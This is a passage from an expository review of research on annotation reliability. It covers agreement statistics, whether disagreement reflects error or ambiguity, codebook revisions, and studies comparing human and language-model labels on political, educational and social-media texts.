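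Some researchers choose not to report an agreement figure. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), two researchers sorted students' prompts into 42 subcategories and settled every disagreement by consensus. They didn't report kappa because they thought it would measure how vague a definition still was at the time, not the quality of the definition they eventually agreed on. That is a reasonable view of how codebooks develop, but without the figure, readers can't tell how often two people working independently would have agreed.

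A project can also drop the difficult items from its gold standard. For *Sentiment Polarity Detection for Software Development* (2017), three coders labelled each of 4,800 posts. The project dropped every post that one coder had called positive and another negative, even when two of the three agreed, and kept the remaining 92% as the gold standard. The paper calculated agreement on the full set, including the posts it dropped, and got a respectable average kappa of 0.74.

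In Bayerl and Paul's data, agreement averaged 74% in studies set up to investigate agreement itself and 86% in studies that needed labels good enough to train or test software. Researchers in the second group may have trained their annotators more thoroughly, but they also had more reason to want high agreement, which may have contributed to the difference.

Researchers also report their use of human coders inconsistently. A review of articles in seven political science journals from 2010 to 2024 found 258 that mentioned human coders, 150 of which used human coding to produce data for the article. Of these 150, 30% gave no measure of reliability, 37% described the coders inadequately or not at all, and 41% didn't explain the procedure well enough for anyone to repeat it. Only 29% met all three standards. Most of the reported reliability figures were high, though one article had an alpha of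 0.41. If researchers are more likely to leave out a bad figure than a good one, the published record makes human coding look more reliable than it is. Readers can't check this from the articles, which omit the figures they would need.

### From agreement to accuracy

Even an honest agreement figure doesn't directly show how often annotators are right. Suppose two people answer the same yes/no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on an item makes the other's no more likely. They agree when both are right, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items, and when both are wrong, which happens on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In total they agree on 68%. If each has accuracy p, then

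agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving this for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 85% therefore implies that each annotator is right about 92% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 8%, which would require both to be wrong almost always.)

This calculation holds only if the two annotators make independent mistakes. If they do, and each is right 92% of the time, both are wrong on fewer than 1% of items. But real annotators read the same codebook, often went through the same training, and can be fooled by the same misleading sentence. Suppose a tenth of the items mislead both annotators every time, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. Overall agreement of 85% then implies an accuracy of about 82%, not 92%.

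Grimmer and colleagues show that agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy even if annotators' errors aren't independent. When two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + agreement) / 2. At 85% agreement the limit is 92.5%, so the estimate of 92% was close to the highest possible. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because two annotators who always agree could always be wrong.

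Disagreement is thus firmer evidence than agreement, at least for items with one correct label. The 81% average agreement in Bayerl and Paul's studies means that annotators' average accuracy can't have been more than about 90%. For the InstructGPT contractors, the limit is about 86%. The same limit applies to work that looks like simple fact-finding. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people recorded what research papers disclose about their annotators. Two of them working separately gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most 89.6%. The paper calls the corresponding alpha of 0.585 "decent", although Krippendorff would call it unreliable.

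Combining several people's labels can be more accurate than using any one person's, but only if their mistakes differ. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still right only 80% of the time.

In the manifesto data, Abercrombie and colleagues' three trained students independently chose the same label for 47 statements. Their label matched the official one, chosen by the project's expert, on 36 of these and differed on 11. With more than 50 categories to choose from, three unrelated mistakes would almost never produce the same label. On those 11 statements, either the students shared a misreading or the official label was wrong, and the agreement figure is the same in both cases.

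### When human annotators use a model

Crowd workers can now make the same mistakes as one another because they use the same language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise model-written text. Veselovsky and colleagues later estimated the share at around 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use models and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half.

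Both studies are from the early days of ChatGPT and measured writing, not labelling. Picking a label takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer workers may bother to get help. But those who do are harder to catch, because a label contains no prose for a detector to examine.

Annotators who use the same model could do considerable damage to an evaluation. Suppose the two annotators who were each right 80% of the time and agreed on 68% of items now each hand a random 40% of the items to one model. The model is also right 80% of the time, makes mistakes unrelated to theirs, and gives both people the same answer. Their labels are no more accurate than before, but their agreement rises to 73%, which a researcher would probably read as a sign of better work.

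The model's agreement with either person's labels rises even more, from 68% to 81%, because some of those labels are now its own. A researcher would find that the model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, even though it is exactly as accurate as they are.

### Trained experts with a good codebook

Defenders of human labels can reply that much of this evidence comes from hurried workers or badly designed categories. Trained experts with a clear codebook do sometimes agree much better. For *HebID* (2025), two of the paper's authors labelled sentences from Hebrew political texts according to which of 12 identities they expressed, such as "Liberal" or "Zionist". On a sample of 304 sentences, their mean kappa was 0.77, and no identity fell below 0.70. The political science review reports an alpha of 0.86 between its author and an experienced collaborator, who judged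 whether articles described their coding procedures in minimal detail.

Expertise alone does not seem to ensure agreement. In Bayerl and Paul's studies, experts agreed with each other on 81% of items, and so did novices, though the novices were mostly linguistics students rather than members of the public. Bayerl and Paul also cite a project in which medical experts agreed on whether patients smoked in only 60% of cases. Radiologists disagree about chest X-rays, and the PhDs in the study by Bojić and colleagues couldn't agree on sarcasm.

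Long training doesn't always produce high agreement on a difficult task either. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Their agreement was still too low for the labels to be used to train a classifier, partly because the guidelines didn't make clear whether to label implied evaluations or only explicit ones. A better codebook would fix that, but it may not help when several labels are plausible for the same passage, which the paper argues can happen.

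Abercrombie and colleagues met their students between rounds of training to discuss disagreements and improve the guidelines. Kappa on individual statements rose from 0.35 to 0.56, then fell to 0.40. This doesn't look like steady progress, though some of the movement may be chance because each round had only 60 statements. However, they cite Lacewell and Werner (2013), who got higher agreement on manifestos than Mikhaylov and colleagues had and credit continuing training with producing reliable labels. They also cite Gemenis, who blames the complexity of the categories rather than the coders.

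The reply is therefore strongest when the categories are fairly concrete and the annotators know the codebook very well. Many projects don't meet those conditions. In the political science review, students or research assistants did the labelling in about 42% of the articles that used human coders, and the authors did it themselves in 16%. Authors who label their own data know what they meant by each category, but they may also share assumptions that are missing from the written rules. A harder test is to give the task to people who had no part in designing it, as Nakamura and colleagues did with their 14 political science studies.

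## Whether disagreement is error or ambiguity

Suppose two people give the geography student's goal a 2 and a third gives it a 1. The third person may have misread the student's answer, or the codebook may allow both labels. Adding annotators helps only if the third person misread the answer.

If 2 is the correct label and each annotator independently has a 70% chance of choosing it over a 1, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of 25 98%. If instead both labels are defensible and 70% of competent readers prefer the 2, a majority of 25 will still almost always choose the 2, but the extra annotators only measure how popular each reading is. The annotators produce the same mix of 1s and 2s in both cases, so counting labels can't separate error from ambiguity.

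Adding annotators can also make the majority label less accurate. If a sentence is so misleading that each annotator has only a 30% chance of labeling it correctly, the majority vote of 25 annotators will be wrong 98% of the time.

### Relabelling 14 political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues studied why models and people disagree. Each of 14 published studies supplied 100 texts and one yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled every text, as did the three researchers, who are doctoral students at Harvard. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts for one question. Half of those texts were ones the models had agreed on most, and half were ones they had agreed on least. People and models used the same codebook for each question.

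The three students agreed almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than chance on others.

| Does the text contain or concern... | Alpha among the students | Average raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

One of the disputed texts on emotive rhetoric is a speech in which a minister thanks a colleague for an effective campaign. The codebook defines emotive rhetoric as language that provokes an emotional response, and doesn't mention routine courtesies.

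Models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. In the seven tasks with the higher alphas, the students averaged 0.61 among themselves, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues call human and model labelling "observationally equivalent", meaning the agreement figures are no reason to prefer the human labels.

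They then checked whether people and models disagree about the same texts. For each text, they set one student's label aside and classed the text as clear if the other two students agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the more reliable tasks, models matched the label set aside on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

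The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the students. The researchers measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. The measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.08 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.25 on texts where they weren't. An 11–2 split among the models would give about 0.25. Crowd workers were also more divided on the texts that divided the students, although they agreed with the students less than the models did in 11 of the 14 tasks.

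Nakamura and colleagues infer from these patterns that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the codebook, not from mistakes that only models make.

### Hard texts with one right answer

The drop from 89% to 66% rules out the explanation that every annotator made random mistakes at the same rate on every text. If that were so, a disagreement between two students would not help predict whether a model would match the third. The drop means that some texts are harder for everyone, though a hard text can still have one correct label.

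Suppose 100 texts each have exactly one correct label. Every annotator, human or model, is right 98% of the time on 75 easy texts and 70% of the time on 25 hard ones, and all mistakes are independent. In the held-out test, a model would match the third person on 90% of the texts where the other two agree and 66% of the texts where they differ, almost exactly the figures from the more reliable tasks. Any two people would agree on 87% of the texts, which is also the students' average in those tasks. Annotator error alone can therefore produce figures like these, even when no text is ambiguous.

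This doesn't make error a better explanation than ambiguity, because every figure stays the same if "right 70% of the time" becomes "70% of competent readers prefer this label". Error and ambiguity also predict the same results, at least in this kind of test.

A majority vote doesn't separate error from ambiguity. When Nakamura and colleagues combined the three students' labels by majority, the models' agreement with the human labels (alpha) rose by 0.08 on average. The vote may have removed mistakes, but alpha would also rise if the vote picked the more popular of two defensible readings.

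If the students disagreed because they lacked expertise, specialists should have agreed more often. For a comparison reported in the study's appendix, the researchers recruited five political scientists with doctorates, two who worked on the subject of one task and three on the subject of another. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where models had agreed most, and 60% of the time on the texts where models had agreed least. The students' figures were the same. This suggests that expertise doesn't resolve the hard cases, though there were only 20 texts of each kind, and the specialists had the same short codebooks as everyone else.

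Crowd workers agreed with one another on only 60% of the easy texts, which specialists, students and models nearly all labelled the same way. Most of that disagreement must be error, and a project could reduce it by hiring more workers or more careful ones.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether length, rare words, hedging, negation, unclear pronouns or typing errors predicted disagreement. Students disagreed more on longer texts, but no other feature clearly predicted their disagreement, and none of the six clearly predicted disagreement among models. If the texts were just hard to read, more of these features should have mattered. The researchers suspect that the difficulty is in how a passage relates to the rule. For instance, a speaker from the Maldives calls climate change a threat to the country's survival, and annotators have to decide whether that makes it a security issue.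 This suggests gaps in the codebook rather than misreading, but a clear rule can also be hard to apply to a plainly worded text.

### The annotators and their codebooks

The three students had not trained together, labelled a practice batch or settled their differences before the main task. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, and that they haven't compared models with one. As with the Bulgarian tweets, low human agreement is easier for a model to match. The students were also testing their own hypothesis, so evidence from other people would be useful.

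Their codebooks probably created some of the ambiguity. Most of the original studies had not published one, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft a codebook from each article and then corrected the draft. They limited the definition and each rule to ten words. The definition of climate security was "Climate change framed as an international security threat", which leaves a lot to interpretation. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 models that did the labelling, and a codebook worded by a model may be easier for models to follow.

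The researchers checked for this problem with three further studies that had longer codebooks written by people. The first classifies sentences from British manifestos as economic policy, social policy or neither. The second classifies manifesto sentences as nostalgic or not, and the third sorts violent events in Pakistan into 12 types. The students' alpha was 0.51 for the British manifestos and 0.55 for nostalgia, close to the original annotators' 0.45 and 0.56. The Pakistan data have only one original label per event, which isn't enough to calculate the original annotators' alpha. In all three studies, the models again disagreed more on texts that the students disagreed on. Ten-word rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, although longer codebooks can have gaps too.

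Some texts were also damaged or cut off mid-sentence, and the researchers left them that way. Annotators may disagree about such a text because the words they need to classify it are missing. In that case, the remedy is to show them more of the original document.

### Errors of definition and errors of application

*What is a protest anyway?* approaches disagreement from the opposite assumption, that every text has one correct label once the codebook is complete. It also assumes an expert who never misapplies the codebook. Under these assumptions a wrong label has only two possible sources. In an error of definition, the codebook fails to specify the concept that the researcher has in mind. In an error of application, the codebook is clear but the annotator applies it wrongly. (The paper's own terms are conceptualization errors and scoring errors.)

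The paper compares four codebooks that researchers have used to identify protests. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters. Another requires "a large number of people" and includes riots. The codebooks also differ on strikes, hunger strikes and online protests. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows could therefore count as describing a protest under one codebook but not another. If two annotators disagree about the report because their codebook doesn't mention violence, adding a sentence that says whether violent events count will resolve the disagreement.

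According to *What is a protest anyway?*, models make gaps in a definition easier to miss. Human annotators often ask whether strikes count, or how many people make a protest. A model given only the word "protest" will usually return a plausible label with those questions unanswered.

A faulty definition may not cause annotators to disagree. Suppose a researcher wants to count peaceful protests, and 150 of 1,000 news articles report one while another 50 report riots. If the codebook doesn't mention violence and every annotator includes the riots, they agree on every article but the count is 200 instead of 150, an error that more annotators or a better model won't fix.

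*What is a protest anyway?* simulates this problem. A perfect expert labels 1,000 artificial events, an error-prone model labels 10,000, and a statistical method uses the expert's labels to correct the model's. The researcher wants to estimate how peaceful protests affect an outcome that violent protests push in the opposite direction. When the codebook excludes violent protests, the corrected estimates centre on the true effect, and a more accurate model makes them more precise. When the codebook doesn't mention violence, the estimates remain biased even if the model's own error rate is zero.

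The simulation contains no texts, human annotators or language models. It shows what follows if each item has one correct label, but it can't show that real texts have one. The paper excludes "truly ambiguous documents", and an earlier draft of *What is a protest anyway?* limited the argument to "positivist tasks", those with a single correct label. The paper doesn't contradict Nakamura and colleagues, because it sets aside the texts that concern them most.

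It is also hard to know when a codebook is complete. *What is a protest anyway?* suggests two standards, though it acknowledges that neither is fully adequate. A codebook could count as complete if experts in the field agree that it covers everything relevant, or if two experts who have only the codebook label texts separately and agree almost perfectly. Researchers who use the second standard can never find a text that is ambiguous under a complete codebook, because any disagreement between the experts counts as proof that the codebook is incomplete. The numeral rule for students' goals would easily meet the second standard.

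### Rewriting a codebook as a test

Researchers can find out how much disagreement comes from a codebook by improving it and relabelling the texts. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on one of their least reliable tasks. The texts were advice to American leaders during Cold War crises, and annotators had to decide whether each passage was mainly about an adversary's politics or military matters. One of the three students wrote a more detailed codebook, then all three students and the 13 models relabelled the same 100 texts.

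Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models also reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Two of the smallest models did worse than before, possibly because they handle longer instructions badly.

The students had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new codebook, so their improvement may overstate the codebook's effect. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test. The researchers randomly gave ten workers the old codebook and 12 the new one, with the same 20 texts. The new codebook made the workers more consistent with one another, with an alpha of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for the old one. It did not clearly bring them closer to the students' reading. Their agreement with the students was 66%, compared with 60% for the old codebook, and the difference could be chance.

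The researchers say the new codebook has clearer definitions and more explicit rules. But the old and new versions in their appendix have nearly identical definitions and rules, and the main addition is four sample passages, two political and two military. If the annotators used these versions, the samples probably account for most of the new codebook's effect.

With the old codebook, two students disagreed on 36% of the texts on average. With the new one, alpha was 0.64, which means they disagreed on about 18% if they still answered yes and no about equally often. The rewrite would then have removed half of the disagreement. The rest could come from mistakes, remaining gaps in the codebook or ambiguity that no codebook would remove without changing the concept. Another rewrite might reduce it further, so this kind of test can show that some disagreement was avoidable but can't prove that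 the rest is unavoidable.

Nakamura and colleagues took a more direct approach with United Nations speeches about climate change. One of the three, a student, read the academic literature on how governments turn an issue into a security matter and wrote a fuller codebook. All three then labelled 200 randomly chosen passages and noted where a different label would also be defensible. The student reviewed every passage that anyone had flagged or on which the labels differed. After this review, 24 passages (12%) remained ambiguous.

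This is better evidence of ambiguity than disagreement alone, because the annotators had to consider whether the other label could be justified. But one person made the final decisions, and the researchers recommend calling a text ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative can't be ruled out, so a different team might have reached a noticeably different number.

The new climate codebook also shows how a rewrite can change the concept. In the original study, Arias defined the concept partly by whether a speaker treats climate change as a matter for the UN Security Council. The new definition drops that condition and accepts any existential threat that requires urgent action. Nakamura and colleagues cite one speech as ambiguous under the original definition because it lists climate change alongside refugees, war and violence as challenges that need urgent action. Their new codebook uses the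 same speech as an example of a yes. Annotators will now agree about it, but only because the researchers picked an answer. If that answer doesn't fit what Arias wanted to measure, the rewrite has increased agreement but made the labels less valid.

### Consequences for the three positions

When a better codebook removes disagreement, it strengthens the case for keeping human labels as the standard. The Cold War task suggests that Dell and Rambachan's advice to refine the definition can work. With a clearer definition, careful reading gives a more stable label to check a model against. But this doesn't restore human annotators' privileged status, because the newer models also improved with the better codebook.

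Disagreement caused by a vague codebook is also a reason to doubt existing gold standards. If annotators had to guess what the codebook meant, a model loses points whenever its labels reflect a different interpretation. Researchers should fix the codebook and relabel the texts before concluding that the model is worse.

When annotators still disagree despite a good codebook, their disagreement supports the view of Plank and others that some texts have no single correct label. Ludwig and colleagues rely on careful reading by experts, but experts who read those texts carefully label them differently. Bisbee and Spirling's leading model does no better, because a more capable model can't get closer to the correct label if two labels are defensible. A researcher can still say that the human label has no special authority, but the model's label has none either. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting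 the range of results that the defensible labels allow.

How much this matters depends on the task. The students agreed on 99% of the campaign messages, so a single set of labels is probably good enough for negative campaigning. They agreed on only 53% of the speeches in the emotive rhetoric task, but the researchers didn't try a better codebook there. Adding a sentence about parliamentary courtesies to it might resolve many of those disputes, or only a few.

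## Whether machines can be shown to label better than people

A classifier trained on human labels can become more accurate than the people who supplied them. Suppose 1,000 student goals are all fully specific, but hurried annotators give the top mark to only 800 of them, and their mistakes follow no pattern. A classifier that learns one rule for goals of this kind will match the most labels by giving every goal the top mark. It will then be right about all 1,000, even though 200 of its training labels were wrong.

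This backfires when annotators make the same mistake. If 60% of the labels are wrong because most annotators misread the codebook, the classifier learns the misreading and gets all 1,000 goals wrong. It is less accurate than its training labels, 40% of which were right.

### Formulas that beat the psychologists they imitated

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on expert judges. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. These formulas used no information about the diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists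 whose ratings they predicted. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

Researchers already knew that a formula fitted to real outcomes could beat clinical intuition. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* recounts that Paul Meehl had reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book. Goldberg, by contrast, fitted his formulas only to the psychologists' own ratings.

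Goldberg's explanation is that people apply their own methods inconsistently. A tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on two days, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a formula also loses any good judgment that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg's equation for the net effect on accuracy is

advantage of the formula = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

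All four quantities are correlations:

- Re is between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores (0.46).
- Rs is between a typical psychologist's ratings and the formula that imitates them (0.77).
- G is between that formula and the best possible one (0.68).
- C is between what the psychologist's formula misses in the ratings and what the best formula misses in the diagnoses (0.08).

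The first half of the equation is what the formula gains from consistency, about 0.07, and the second half is what it loses by missing some of the psychologist's judgment, about 0.05, so the net gain is small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula's.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than imitating a typical psychologist. A formula fitted to the average reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

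The formula for the average psychologist fell well short of the best weighted sum of the same 11 scores, which reached 0.46, because its weights were wrong. Averaging 29 people removes most individual quirks, so most of the shortfall must come from misjudgments that the psychologists shared and their formulas reproduced. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser about this problem. The diagnoses were also human judgments, so even 0.46 measures agreement with other clinicians.

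### Human agreement as a ceiling

Many machine-learning researchers believe that a model can't agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other, and Mozetič and colleagues suspected such a limit for their tweet classifiers. This belief can lead to expensive data collection. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a team that collected new word-similarity ratings after models reached human agreement on the old ones, because the team assumed the old ratings could no longer show whether models were improving.

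Richie and colleagues used a simulation to test the belief. Two simulated annotators independently label items yes or no. Each item has a number, x, and the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^−x), so a higher x makes a yes more likely. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and a simple classifier learns from the combined labels. Both annotators then label the same 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the classifier and the annotators.

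The classifier does better because it always picks the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes picks the less likely one. A model that always gives the majority's reading of an ambiguous text has the same advantage.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for answering yes, made them more consistent, let them use a second variable hidden from the classifier, or added randomness to the classifier's answers. The classifier still beat the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. Differences between the annotators increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In seven of the eight combinations where it lost, its answers were partly random. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent, had identical thresholds and relied heavily on the hidden variable.

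Agreement between annotators is therefore not a ceiling on a classifier's agreement with them. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 real systems that exceeded it. But all of these results concern agreement with annotators. If both simulated annotators said yes too readily, the classifier would learn to do the same, and its agreement with them would still be high. A model that exceeds the agreement between annotators may avoid their scattered mistakes but still repeat every mistake they share.

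Language models usually haven't trained on a project's own labels, so the mechanism applies to them only loosely. They learn from the writing of very many people, so one writer's slips should matter little, but a widespread prejudice could easily persist. Testing is needed to show whether they label more accurately than people, and the result depends on how the test determines the correct label.

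### Guessing a politician's party

Törnberg checked labels against a recorded fact, the party of the politician who wrote each message. In the American part of the test, GPT-4 and several kinds of annotator judged 500 Twitter messages from an election campaign, half by Republicans and half by Democrats. The annotators included three experts with doctorates in political science or related fields. Ten crowd workers answered each question, and Törnberg threw out the answers of anyone who failed a control question.

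| Who or what guessed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Experts, average | 83.0% |
| BERT, an older language model trained on 10,000 messages | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers, average | 80.4% |
| Word-count classifier trained on the same messages | 79.2% |

GPT-4's lead over the experts' majority vote is too large to be chance. But people took part only in the American test. In the other ten countries, GPT-4 was compared only with the two trained classifiers, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it beat human coders in all 11 countries.

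How much the test resembles interpreting a text is debatable. A classifier that only counts words was almost as accurate as the average crowd worker, so much of the task is knowing which words each party uses. In one message, a politician said that Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps people understand the condition. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the writer was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly classified the writer as a Republican, and the explanation it generated when prompted mentioned the party's opposition to abortion. The inference is clever, but an annotator coding whether the message takes a position on abortion should probably answer no.

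Other messages required ordinary comprehension. In one, a politician complained that Mike Pence had held a "superspreader event" in Wisconsin and that Donald Trump had one planned. Both trained classifiers got the party wrong, although almost any reader could tell that a Republican was unlikely to have written the message. GPT-4 got it right, and Törnberg found no message that GPT-4 got wrong when the human coders agreed on the correct party.

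However, GPT-4 and the experts were instructed to make their best guess even when a message contained too little information, whereas many codebooks require annotators to withhold a label unless the text supports it.

### Students and crowd workers against better-qualified people

In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues had crowd workers and the model behind the first version of ChatGPT label tweets and news articles, then compared both sets of labels with those of trained assistants. The model matched the assistants' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did.

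The assistants agreed with one another on only 79% of the labels, so they were far from perfect judges, but their errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. The crowd workers could have been more accurate than the model only if the assistants' labels were wrong on at least an eighth of the texts, and the model made the same mistakes on those texts while the crowd workers avoided them.

The study of 146 coders that Esade summarised, *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025), used harder material, 210 Spanish newspaper articles about towns that owed money to their suppliers. Annotators had to list the towns in each article, count them, say whether the article criticised the municipal government, and identify who made the criticism and whom it was aimed at. The last two questions often require knowing which party a politician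 belongs to and who was in power locally.

The human coders were students at a Spanish business school, 19 years old on average, who each labelled three articles for course credit. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now several generations old, labelled every article twice. All four scored higher than the students on every question, though the weakest, GPT-3.5-turbo, had no statistically clear lead in identifying who made the criticism. The other three also beat the better half of the students. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did better on the difficult articles than the students did on the easy ones.

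Mistakes in the expert labels can't fully explain the students' low scores. Two students who read the same article agreed only 58% of the time on whether it criticised the municipal government, so the students' average accuracy on that question can't have exceeded 79%, whatever the correct answers were. They agreed 37% of the time on who made the criticism. Bermejo and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and the remaining students did significantly better than chance, so they weren't clicking at random.

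The expert labels came from the researchers themselves. One of them labelled all 210 articles, and a second person, either another researcher or a trained assistant, then answered the same questions about each article. The two agreed 91% of the time on whether there was criticism. Where there was criticism, they agreed 73% of the time on its source and its target. Other members of the team settled the disagreements by discussion.

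On the first three questions, the best models matched these final labels nearly as often as the two experts had matched each other. The study therefore shows that models can replace students on this material. An article could have several correct answers to the last two questions, but each annotator gave only one and got full credit if it was among them, so the study can't show how well models identify every source and target of criticism.

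### A judge who didn't know who had labelled what

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had an outside expert compare human and model labels without knowing which were which, rather than treating either set as correct.

Three people labelled 2,560 messages from an AI service for schoolteachers, using a codebook of 72 labels such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have several labels or none. One annotator had a doctorate in education, another a master's degree in education, and the third an undergraduate minor in education and experience of research in industry. They practised together for three rounds before working independently. Five models, released over roughly two years, labelled the same messages using definitions the annotators had written.

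Liu and colleagues first measured agreement in the usual way. For each message, they divided the number of labels two annotators shared by the number of distinct labels the two had used. If one annotator chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and the other chooses only "Grading", the overlap is 1/2. Overlap averaged 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between models and people. On this measure alone, the models appear much worse.

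The judge had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, but took no part in the labelling. In each of 855 comparisons, the judge saw two sets of labels for one message, in random order, and could prefer either set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 comparisons, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The judge preferred one set over the other in 515 of these, and chose the person's labels in 265 of those 515 (51.5%).

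A judge who picked at random would also produce a nearly even split. But random picking would rarely produce differences between models as large as these:

| Model | Share of decided comparisons won against people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

The overall tie between models and people depends on which models were included. Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, and GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, did significantly worse than people. Claude Opus and Gemini Flash did better than people, but each model had only about 100 decided comparisons, so their leads could be chance. The top three models together won 55% of their comparisons with people, which could also be chance.

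Liu and colleagues ranked the annotators by using all the decided comparisons to give each one a strength score. The gap between two scores determines the odds that the judge prefers one annotator to the other. Claude Opus came first, but it would be expected to win only about 52% of comparisons with the best of the three people. It would be expected to win about 71% against GPT-4o. Choosing the right model therefore mattered much more than choosing between a person and a good model.

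The results also varied by label. When a label appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues counted how often the judge preferred that set.

| Label | Preferred when a person used it | Preferred when a model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered Scaffolding | 86% | 27% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Multimedia Use for Instruction | 71% | 35% |
| English Language Arts Skills Development | 30% | 61% |
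| Research and Source Analysis | 33% | 62% |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |

People did clearly better on 15 labels. Liu and colleagues think these labels require an annotator to recognise a teaching purpose that the message doesn't state. For example, "Generate Summative Assessments" covers tests of what pupils have learned by the end of a unit, but not quizzes that help them learn during it. A teacher may ask for ten questions on fractions without saying what they are for. The models applied such labels too often.

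On 12 other labels, the judge preferred how the models applied them, mostly because the human annotators had left out labels that the judge thought belonged. The annotators had agreed fairly well on when to use the label for English language arts, with an overlap of 0.48, so a conventional study would have trusted them, but the judge thought they used it too rarely. This looks like a shared error, and their practice rounds may have encouraged it.

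These figures for single labels are rough. A typical label had only 18 relevant comparisons, so a percentage could easily be off by 20 points. The judge also chose between whole sets, so each label's figure partly reflects the other labels in its set. If the judge preferred sets with more labels, that could explain some of the results too. The three best models gave more labels per message than people did, while GPT-4o gave no labels to 41% of messages, compared with 2% for people.

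A more basic problem is that only one expert acted as judge. Nobody knows how often a second expert would have made the same choices, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the human annotators. The three annotators had also recorded how they would handle borderline cases. If the researchers wanted a strict reading of "English Language Arts Skills Development", the annotators applied it correctly and the judge preferred a different concept.

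Even so, the study undermines the inference that low agreement means poor labels. The models' labels overlapped with people's much less than people's overlapped with one another's, yet an expert who couldn't see the source liked the better models' labels at least about as much as the human ones.

In a much smaller study, some models came closer to the gold standard than people did, but experts rated the models' labels lower. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) had three researchers write a short label for each of 15 sentences, then rate one another's labels, those of six small models and the gold standard. One sentence said that the speaker could ask a voice assistant about the weather. The gold label was "weather", and models produced labels such as "weather forecast", while people wrote "functional usage" and "device feature".

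Parfenova and colleagues measured a label's distance from the gold standard by the difference in ratings. A label that the experts rated higher than the gold label therefore counted as a deviation, just as a worse label did, so a distance measure like this can penalise an improvement. The study used only 15 sentences and agreement among the coders was low (an alpha of 0.2), so it can't establish whether people or machines label better.

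### Uneven performance across tasks

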